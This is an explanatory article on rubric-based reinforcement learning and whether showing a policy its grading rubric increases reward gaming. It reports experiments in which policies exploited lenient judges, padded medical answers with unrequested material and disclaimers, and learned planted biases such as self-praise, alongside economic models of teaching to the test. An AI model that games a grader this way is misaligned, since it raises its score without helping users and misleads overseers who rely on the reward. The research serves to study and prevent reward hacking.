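# Does Showing a Model Its Grading Rubric Increase Reward Gaming?

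## What is a rubric reward, and who can see the rubric?

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a scorer grades the answer, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the grading by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code against tests. Most requests to language models, such as those for medical advice, an overview of a research field or a short story, can't be checked this way.

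A rubric reward scores a model's answer against a checklist instead of an answer key. An expert, or more often another language model, writes a list of weighted criteria for a prompt. A separate model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Researchers first used rubrics mainly to test models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train a model on medical and scientific questions, and other groups have since done the same for creative writing and instruction following.

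Developers who train a model with rubric rewards must decide whether to show the rubric to the model being trained, called the policy. Showing it could speed up learning by making the goal explicit, but it could also train the policy to satisfy the rubric instead of serving the reader. No published experiment seems to have varied only whether the policy is given the rubric and then measured reward gaming, so any answer has to rely on less direct evidence.

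### From checklist to score

HealthBench is a public benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. In one of them, a user writes that their left ear has hurt mildly for a couple of days and that they have some standard ear drops from the pharmacy. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) reproduces two of the criteria for this message. One rewards an answer that explains possible causes of mild ear pain, such as infection, earwax or swimmer's ear, and the other penalises an answer that recommends the drops without asking anything about them.

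The full rubric is longer (HealthBench rubrics average about eleven criteria), but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented weights, that explaining the causes earns 6 points and recommending the drops blind costs 4. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. For a negative criterion, then, a 1 means that the fault is present. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, compute the reward as

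$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

An answer's points are divided by the most it can earn, so a perfect answer scores 1 however many criteria its rubric has. An answer that explains the causes but also recommends the unidentified drops scores (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33.

Other groups calculate the reward slightly differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively, so that an answer earns points for avoiding misinformation, and use fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single mark out of ten, which did best overall in their tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give points both for merits present and for faults absent, then divide by the sum of the weights' absolute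 values. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the formula of Zhou and colleagues can go below zero.

### How the score changes the policy

Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Researchers call each answer a rollout, and the group had 64 of them in the original work and 16 in that of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores every rollout, and the algorithm works out how far each one stands above or below its group:

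$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one. It also limits how far a single update can go. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

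With the invented weights, a group of four answers to the ear-pain message might come out like this:

| Answer | Explains causes | Recommends drops blind | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.33 | +0.28 |
| C | no | no | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| D | no | yes | −0.67 | −1.39 |

Answer B recommends drops that nobody has identified, but training still pushes the policy towards it because the other answers in its group score lower on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage depends only on its value relative to the others in its group, which is why trainers often sample many more answers per prompt with GRPO than with older methods.

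The exact normalisation therefore hardly matters. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, the four answers score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but their advantages are the same as before. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that the denominator cancels in this way as long as every rollout in the group shares it.

The policy learns from a criterion only when its rollouts differ on it. If none of sixteen answers asks what the drops are, no score rewards asking. Zhou and colleagues call this the exploration bottleneck, because training can reinforce only what the policy already produces occasionally. Their remedy is to show the policy some of the criteria while it writes, so that good answers turn up sooner. By the same logic, bad habits that the judge scores highly might turn up sooner too.

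### Who reads the rubric, and when

The rubric can reach the policy, or stay away from it, in several ways.

| Arrangement | In the policy's prompt during training | In the policy's prompt in use | Who else reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | no | no | the judge |
| Visible throughout | yes | yes | the judge |
| Visible, then withdrawn | at first, then less and less | no | the judge |
| Teacher-only | no | no | a teacher copy of the model |
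| Published | the trainer decides | the user decides | anyone |
| Stated in the request | yes, as far as the request goes | yes, as far as the request goes | the judge |

The rubric is normally hidden from the policy during training. In the ear-pain case, the policy sees only the user's message, while the judge sees the message, the answer and the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues train this way, as do Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which covers short fiction and health questions. The policy can still learn about a hidden rubric from its scores. Many criteria are generic, and Yang and colleagues point out that templates such as "well-organized" recur from prompt to prompt, so the policy has thousands of chances to learn what they reward. Mahmoud and colleagues do put the rubric in the policy's system prompt at one point, but only to take a measurement during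 evaluation. They don't train on those answers, so their rubric counts as hidden.

If the rubric is visible throughout, the policy reads the criteria before it answers, both during and after training. This suits a company that can write its own standards into every prompt, but someone asking about a sore ear has no rubric to supply, and a policy that has always had one might answer less well without it.

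Withdrawing the rubric is meant to deal with that. Zhou and colleagues call the early help a scaffold. Within each group, one rollout gets the most criteria, the next gets fewer, and the last gets none. The share for the whole group also shrinks as training goes on. When the algorithm updates the policy, it treats every answer as a reply to the question alone, even if the policy saw criteria while writing it.

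In the teacher-only arrangement of Bablani and colleagues, two copies of the model receive different prompts. The teacher gets the criteria, without their weights, as one list of things the response should do and another of things it should not. The policy gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher goes through that answer, without writing its own, and gives the probability of each next word. The policy trains to match those probabilities, a method called distillation. No judge takes part in the training. The policy therefore learns from a model that was told to ask about the drops, though its own prompt never includes that instruction.

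A rubric can also be public, whichever arrangement in the table the developer uses. Anyone can download HealthBench, for example. Bablani and colleagues trained on 2,000 of its conversations and tested on 2,500 others. Gunjal and colleagues publicly released their own medical and scientific rubric sets. Even if a published rubric is hidden from every prompt, the model may have seen it in its pretraining data.

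Users can also state the criteria themselves. If the person with the sore ear had asked the model to say what might be causing it, and to check what the drops are before recommending them, the policy would know both criteria without a trainer showing it a rubric. Instruction-following tasks come close to this. So do many automatically written rubrics, because a language model writes them by translating the query's requirements into criteria, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes. Most prompts probably already reveal part of the rubric, and the experimenter chooses whether to reveal the rest.

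### What counts as gaming

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the rubric score while the answer gets no better, or gets worse, by the standard that the rubric stands for. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

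Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is whatever the judge's biases add, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Gaming happens when the average of $B$ rises over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

By this definition, a policy is gaming the rubric when it keeps gaining points without further benefit to the user. Writing to a criterion is not gaming in itself. A policy that learns to mention swimmer's ear because a criterion rewards it may well be giving the user better advice, which is the purpose of the rubric reward.

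An answer can earn reward it does not deserve in two ways, which Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish. In judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the answer did not meet. For example, a lenient judge might tick the box for an answer that says ear pain can have several causes but names none. In rubric omission, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. With only the two ear-pain criteria, an answer could list twenty causes, get several wrong, ask about the drops in the last line, and still earn the full reward of 1.00 from a judge that makes no mistakes. *RubricArmor* gives similar cases, in which a poor response earns the full reward from a rubric that a language model wrote directly from the query. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that should appear but can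 hardly list all the ways an answer might become bloated, tangential or subtly false.

The equation above fits judge error better than rubric omission, because in it everything except quality and noise comes from the judge. It covers both only if $B$ also includes what the rubric rewards by mistake.

A visible rubric shows the policy exactly which criteria earn reward and, by implication, what the rubric omits. It reveals much less about where the judge is lenient. Showing the rubric would probably increase gaming that exploits its omissions first, though this is an inference from how the training works, not a finding.

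### Why the score cannot show it

A trainer who watches the reward sees only $J$. If the average reward on the ear-pain message climbs from 0.33 to 1.00, the policy may have learned to find out what the drops are before recommending them, or it may have learned to add a vague question that the judge accepts. The reward curve would look the same in both cases. In two runs by Yang and colleagues on science questions, the late training rewards were 94.8 and 95.7 percent, but a stronger judge scored the two models seven points apart on a separate test.

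One remedy is to have a stronger judge grade the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies and keep the prompts, rubrics and formula unchanged, so any gap between the panel's reward and the training judge's reward comes from the judging. Cost is the reason not to train on the stronger judge. The one that Yang and colleagues use for checking costs twenty times as much as their training judge. They warn against reading much into the size of the gap at any one moment, because one judge may be stricter. They look instead for the training judge's score to keep rising after the stronger judge's score has peaked and begun to fall. A constant difference in strictness cannot produce that pattern, but they concede that a stronger judge whose own errors shift as the policy changes could. Neither group treats its stronger judge as ground truth.

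A stronger judge with the same rubric will still miss whatever the rubric omits. Catching those omissions requires a rubric-free judgement, in which people or strong models compare two answers without seeing the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two kinds of judgement can disagree about which of two models is better. Motwani and colleagues found that the training reward rose steadily while the policy's win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

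Models that judge answers without a rubric have biases of their own. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's survey for practitioners, lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for answers the judge itself wrote. Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. On a strict instruction-following test, the policy trained with this bonus scored 23.7, against 33.3 for a policy trained without it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same habits the bonus encouraged. Human readers are a useful check on such biases, and Motwani and colleagues asked people to compare their final model's stories with those of the untrained model.

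## Does a policy game a rubric it never sees?

Yes, policies that train on hidden rubrics learn to raise their scores without giving better answers, and in some experiments their answers get clearly worse. Measuring how much harm a visible rubric does therefore requires comparing it with a hidden one.

The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection, and the policy never saw them.

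They trained the policy twice in each domain, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same. Before training, they compared both judges with the majority verdict of their three-model reference panel. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both domains. The weak one agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and it erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly marked about 20 percent of all criteria as met and about 4 percent as unmet.

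### How a weak judge gets exploited

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts after every 25 training steps. They then looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

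If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points in one interval, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40 percent. This rate is probably an underestimate, because a criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model dissents.

| Domain | Judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | weak | rises from 63% to 75% |
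| Medicine | strong | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | strong | stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was for things that none of the panel models could find in its answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so using the larger model didn't fix the problem.

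A rising rate could mean that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge, or that it has run out of real improvements and the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a growing share of new credit. But the answers did eventually get worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, which used yet another model as its judge, the score rose from 0.214 for the untrained model to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Hidden-rubric training with a weak judge therefore still improved the model overall, but some of the early gain was lost.

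Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made, using language models to describe and classify them. The mistakes split almost evenly between three types:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts, such as an answer that names an infection as a cause of ear pain when the criterion also asks for earwax.
- The judge credits something that the answer only implies.
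- The judge accepts an answer on the right topic that doesn't make the required point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more answers of a kind that judges already tended to overrate, and it doesn't seem to have developed new ways to exploit the judges.

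### A better judge still prefers worse answers

The strong judge largely eliminates false credit. To see whether the answers had improved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with that judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

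The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training improved only completeness. Overall quality fell with both judges, but more than twice as much with the weak one (2.26 points against 0.95 in medicine, and 1.65 against 0.31 in science).

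The rubric-free comparison is tilted against a policy that writes long lists, though, because its judges are told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice. The result is also milder on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 57 percent of the cases they could decide. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

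Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and 8.6 percent went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

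Across checkpoints, answers to the same prompt got longer as they met more presence criteria, with a correlation of 0.53. They also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with presence criteria. The policy seems to make more mistakes mainly because it says more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation. HealthBench's rubrics put less of their weight on presence criteria, 76.1 percent, which may be one reason the damage there is smaller.

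### The same pattern on physicians' criteria

Rubric-free judges have their own biases, so a second measure is useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses physician-written criteria that were not used in training. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the usual weighted sum as the reward and the rubric shown only to the judge. It then scores the policy on HealthBench in two ways.

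The first score, coverage, uses criteria written for each individual conversation. They are similar in kind to the training criteria but not the same ones. The second, appropriateness, uses HealthBench's 34 physician-consensus criteria, which check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. One criterion, for example, is whether a referral to emergency care is clear or gets lost in other text.

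For the 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The larger model's appropriateness fell too, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early in training. When the smaller model's training was repeated, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One of them was that emergency advice should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

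The measured size of the fall depends on the judge. The main figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians on these criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the gain in coverage was much larger (17.7 points) and the loss in appropriateness much smaller (8.2 points). Coverage rose and appropriateness fell under both judges, so the direction of these changes seems secure, but their size is less certain. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of decided pairs and the other in 94 percent.

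On a set of general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first, appropriateness fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points, compared with 11.2 in science and 7.1 in open-ended dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in writing, where both rubric-free judges also almost always preferred the trained policy. The paper leaves the reason open. Hidden-rubric training evidently doesn't always produce gaming, and results on medical questions may not carry over to other tasks.

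### Is the rubric at fault, or the way the points add up?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gaming to criteria missing from the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to the weighted sum. When every criterion earns points separately, an answer that gets the one important decision wrong can recover the lost points by meeting easier, less important criteria.

In one test, the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

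They then retrained the policy with the same medical criteria, word for word, but scored them differently. In one version, an answer earned points for a group of criteria only if it met all the criteria in that group, and appropriateness was 34.9 instead of 26.0. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark, and appropriateness reached 36.7. Halving the policy's maximum answer length made answers 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

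Changing the sum therefore recovers a third or a little more of the 28-point loss. The rest could come from missing criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue, and the two explanations are compatible. In both, the incentive to pad comes from the reward, which is the same whether or not the policy can read the rubric.

The same experiments include a policy that saw some of the criteria early in training, using the scaffold method of Zhou and colleagues. It ended with an appropriateness of 26.7 and a coverage of 32.1, nearly identical to the hidden-rubric policy. The comparison is weak because the two runs also grouped prompts and answers differently, but it gives no sign that seeing the rubric early made the results worse. A teacher-only policy kept more of its appropriateness (41.7), but its coverage ended slightly below the untrained model's, and it trained with a much shorter limit on answer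 length.

### Can a policy find a bias that nobody told it about?

Unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, Wang and colleagues knew in advance what the policy would exploit, because they planted the flaw themselves, such as a 0.5 bonus for self-praise. One judge scored answers against the rubric, and another looked only for the chosen feature and awarded the bonus. Because the two scores were separate, they could see when the policy started to exploit the bonus.

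The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered each prompt without seeing the rubric or the description of the favored feature, which went only to the judges. The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks whose prompts may reveal part of the rubric. But the planted preference for that feature was added to the reward separately, and the policy could learn about it only from its scores.

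They tried four kinds of bias on each of the two datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began, defined as the point when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | What the second judge rewarded | Step | Odds ratio early in training |
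|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | a warm or reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | a set phrase ("feel free") | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | a favored word ("empower") | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | a fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | a warm or reassuring tone | not found | – |
| HealthBench | a fixed three-part format | not found | – |

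The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in answers that did well on the real rubric and in answers that did badly, using answers from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in the good answers. The policy was quickest to exploit features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the rubric score worked against it and the policy took much longer to adopt it. The pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

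They suggest that the two failures occurred because the favored behavior was too rare for the policy to find by chance. Zhou and colleagues' exploration bottleneck would predict this, and this bottleneck limits what a policy can learn to game from the reward alone.

Exploitation also lowered HealthBench scores. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

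This is the clearest evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a preference it was never told about. It's also an easy case, because the bonus was large and available on every prompt. The rewards that ordinary rubrics give to habits by accident are smaller and less consistent.

### How a hidden rubric leaks through the reward

Even when each prompt's rubric is hidden from the policy, the reward gradually reveals the generic criteria that recur across prompts.

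Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of medical rubrics reward advice to see a doctor, and that the advice is worth a tenth of the points when they do. A policy that ends every answer with this advice gains 6 percent of the points on average, even if it can't detect which rubrics contain the criterion. Always mentioning swimmer's ear would gain little on average, because it earns points on only a handful of prompts. In general, if $d_x$ is the extra reward that a habit earns on prompt $x$, training strengthens the habit when the average of $d_x$ over all prompts is positive, even if the policy has no information about $d_x$ for any particular prompt.

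The amount of feedback also favors learning general habits over the contents of individual rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and went through the data five times, which gives about 80 scored answers for each medical prompt and about a million in total. Eighty scores are little evidence for working out a rubric of 20 or 30 criteria, but a million are plenty for learning that long answers with disclaimers do well.

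None of these papers tests this account directly, but several results fit it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation on test prompts that were not in the training data, so the policy can't have been recalling individual rubrics. They also found that its unaided answers came to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in view. And the policy improved most on the least specific criteria:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
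|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |

Specific statements carry half the weight, so they offered the most reward, yet they improved least. Another possible explanation is that a small model doesn't know many of the facts and can't learn them from a score. Style criteria don't fit the pattern either. They are about as general as disclaimers but improved by less than six points, perhaps because the untrained model already met more than half of them.

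A proper test would keep the criteria the same and vary how often each one recurs across prompts. If the account is right, gaming should weaken as rubrics become less alike. Yang and colleagues do something related by dropping criteria at random during training, but they aim to reduce gaming rather than explain it.

If the account holds, a hidden rubric mainly protects the details specific to a prompt. A policy can learn from the reward alone that medical answers score better when they list many causes, recommend a doctor and end with a question, but it can't easily learn that this particular rubric rewards mentioning swimmer's ear or penalizes recommending the drops. Putting the rubric in the prompt would give it those details before it answers.

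## What changes when the policy knows the criteria?

Showing the policy its rubric can raise the score with or without improving the answer. Suppose a question has 20 relevant points, an answer has room for ten, and the rubric lists eight of the 20. A policy that picks ten points at random without seeing the rubric covers four of the eight on average, for a score of 50 percent. A policy that reads the rubric first covers all eight and scores 100 percent.

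Whether the reader gains depends on how those eight points were chosen for the rubric. In Case A, all 20 points matter equally and the rubric is only a sample of them. The reader gets ten points whether or not the policy sees the rubric, and only eight if the policy sees it and stops after covering it. The whole rise in the score is therefore gaming. While the rubric was hidden, 50 percent was a fair estimate of how much the answer covered, just as a poll of a few voters estimates what all voters think. Showing the policy the rubric makes the score unreliable, as a poll would be if the campaigns knew in advance whom the pollsters would call.

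In Case B, only the eight listed points matter, and the other 12 are padding. The policy behaves exactly as before, but now the score and the true quality both rise from 50 to 100 percent.

Most rubrics probably fall in between. If a listed point is worth $v$ times as much to the reader as an unlisted one, an answer written without seeing the rubric is worth $4v + 6$ on average. An answer written with the rubric is worth $8v + 2$ if the policy fills the remaining space with other relevant points, and $8v$ if it covers only the listed points.

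| Value of a listed point ($v$) | Rubric hidden | Rubric visible, space filled | Rubric visible, policy stops at the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Case A) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 26 | 24 |

If the points in the rubric are worth more than one and a half times as much as other points, even a policy that covers only the rubric's points serves the reader better than one that hasn't seen the rubric.

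The effect of showing the rubric also depends on what the policy would have written without it. A weak policy might think of only three of the 20 points by itself but be able to explain any of them once somebody names it. Showing it the list would take it from three points to eight, a real improvement even in Case A. A strong policy that already knows which points matter would gain little even in Case B.

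### When to announce the exam questions

Economists have studied the same choice in exams. The usual worry is that students who know what a test covers will learn only that. Others argue that without this information, many students would learn nothing. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, shows that either side can be right, depending on how hard learning is for the student.

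He uses speeding as an analogy. Suppose the police can watch only a few stretches of road. If they keep the locations secret, the risk of a fine on any one stretch may be too small to slow anyone down. If they announce the locations, drivers at least slow down there.

In a made-up example, a course has 20 topics and the exam tests eight of them. Knowing a tested topic is worth 10 to a student. Learning a topic takes effort equivalent to 3 for an able student and 6 for a struggling one. If the exam's contents are secret, each topic has a 40 percent chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 4 on average. The able student therefore learns all 20 topics, and the struggling student learns none. If the teacher announces the eight topics, learning each one is worth the full 10, and both students learn only those eight.

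| Student | Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the exam is secret | Topics learned if it is announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Struggling | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what is required, and set a vaguer standard for more able students. Incentives that are too weak when spread over all the material can still work when the teacher concentrates them on part of it.

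The result depends on the examiner being unable to test everything. If the exam covered all 20 topics, there would be nothing to announce. The result also assumes that students respond to the average reward and that the teacher knows roughly what kind of student they are.

### Keeping the weights secret

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows that secrecy about the criteria can help even when the examiner measures everything. One case that prompted the work was the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools, which used a published formula. Some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise their students' median test scores and grades.

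Their model has an employer and a worker with two tasks. The worker finds one task easier than the other, and the employer doesn't know which. If $e_1$ is effort on the easier task and $e_2$ is effort on the harder one, the worker's cost is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 1 and says how much harder the second task is. The employer wants a reasonable amount of both. Pay has to be a simple weighted sum of measured performance on the two tasks, as a rubric reward usually is.

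If the employer publishes equal weights, the worker puts all their effort into the easier task, even when $\lambda$ is only slightly above 1. Paying more for the harder task would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task the worker finds harder. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because workers prefer the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

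The alternative is to let a coin toss decide, after the work is done, which task earns the higher rate. In the simplest version, the chosen task pays $\beta$ per unit and the other pays nothing. If $r$ measures how much the worker dislikes risk, the gap between the two efforts is then

$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}$$

as long as the worker does some of both. A worker who neglects one task may end up with almost no pay, and the more they dislike that prospect, the more evenly they work. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, a worker with $r = 4$ puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With $r = 1$, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about $r = 0.4$, the worker ignores the harder task altogether, just as they would with published weights.

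Secrecy makes the worker more expensive to employ, because a worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay for bearing it. Publishing the weights is therefore better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance accurately. In these limiting cases the employer does almost as well as if they knew the worker's preference.

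The model also extends to many tasks, where rewarding a randomly chosen subset has much the same effect as making the two pay rates more unequal.

### Making real work the cheapest way to score

In both of these models, the scoring rule's coverage is fixed and the question is whether to reveal it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, instead assume that everyone knows the rule and ask whether a good enough rule can make gaming pointless. They consider secrecy a poor defense because people can work out a rule by watching its decisions and because secrecy favors insiders.

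In one model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the activities, only the features they affect, such as test scores. The person does whatever raises the final score most.

Their main example is a class graded on a test and homework. A student can study, which improves both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating raises the test mark faster than studying does, and copying raises the homework mark faster. But matching one hour of study on both marks would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. Studying is therefore the better use of time if the teacher weights the two marks sensibly. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weighting works as long as neither mark counts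 for more than two thirds of the grade.

If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points instead, 48 minutes of dishonest work would match an hour of study. No set of weights could then make studying the student's best choice, because they could always get the same result dishonestly in less time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. If the person can't replace the desired activities with others that score at least as well for less effort, some weighted sum of the features will induce exactly the desired behavior. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce that behavior, a weighted sum can too.

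The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity contributes to each feature, and that features rise smoothly with effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the assumption that people fully understand the rule. It also assumes that they work only hard enough to be reasonably likely to pass, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always want a higher score. A rubric reward is closer to the students' case, because each additional point raises the reward.

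### Applicants who guess the rule

Computer scientists have studied secret decision rules most directly in work on strategic classification, where people change how they look to a rule. A loan applicant might open extra credit cards to improve a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Lenders often keep their rules secret for this reason, but applicants then try to infer them from other people's results.

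*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as a lender's error rate when applicants have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. The paper assumes the lender designed its rule to account for gaming only by applicants who know the rule exactly.

A small example shows how secrecy can backfire. Suppose a lender's applicants will repay only if their true score is 60 or more, and anyone can inflate their score by up to ten points. The lender sets the bar at 70. If everyone knows this, applicants with a true score of 60 or more can reach the bar and pass, the rest can't, and the lender makes no mistakes. Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 69. Those with scores from 60 to 69 inflate them only to 69, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing because they think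 they already pass. This one-point error makes the lender reject everyone with a true score of at least 60 but below 70, though all of them would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive when this enlarged group is big enough, and they find in experiments on a large set of loan requests that it can be substantial. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections. The price of opacity can be negative when applicants' wrong guesses happen to cancel the lender's errors.

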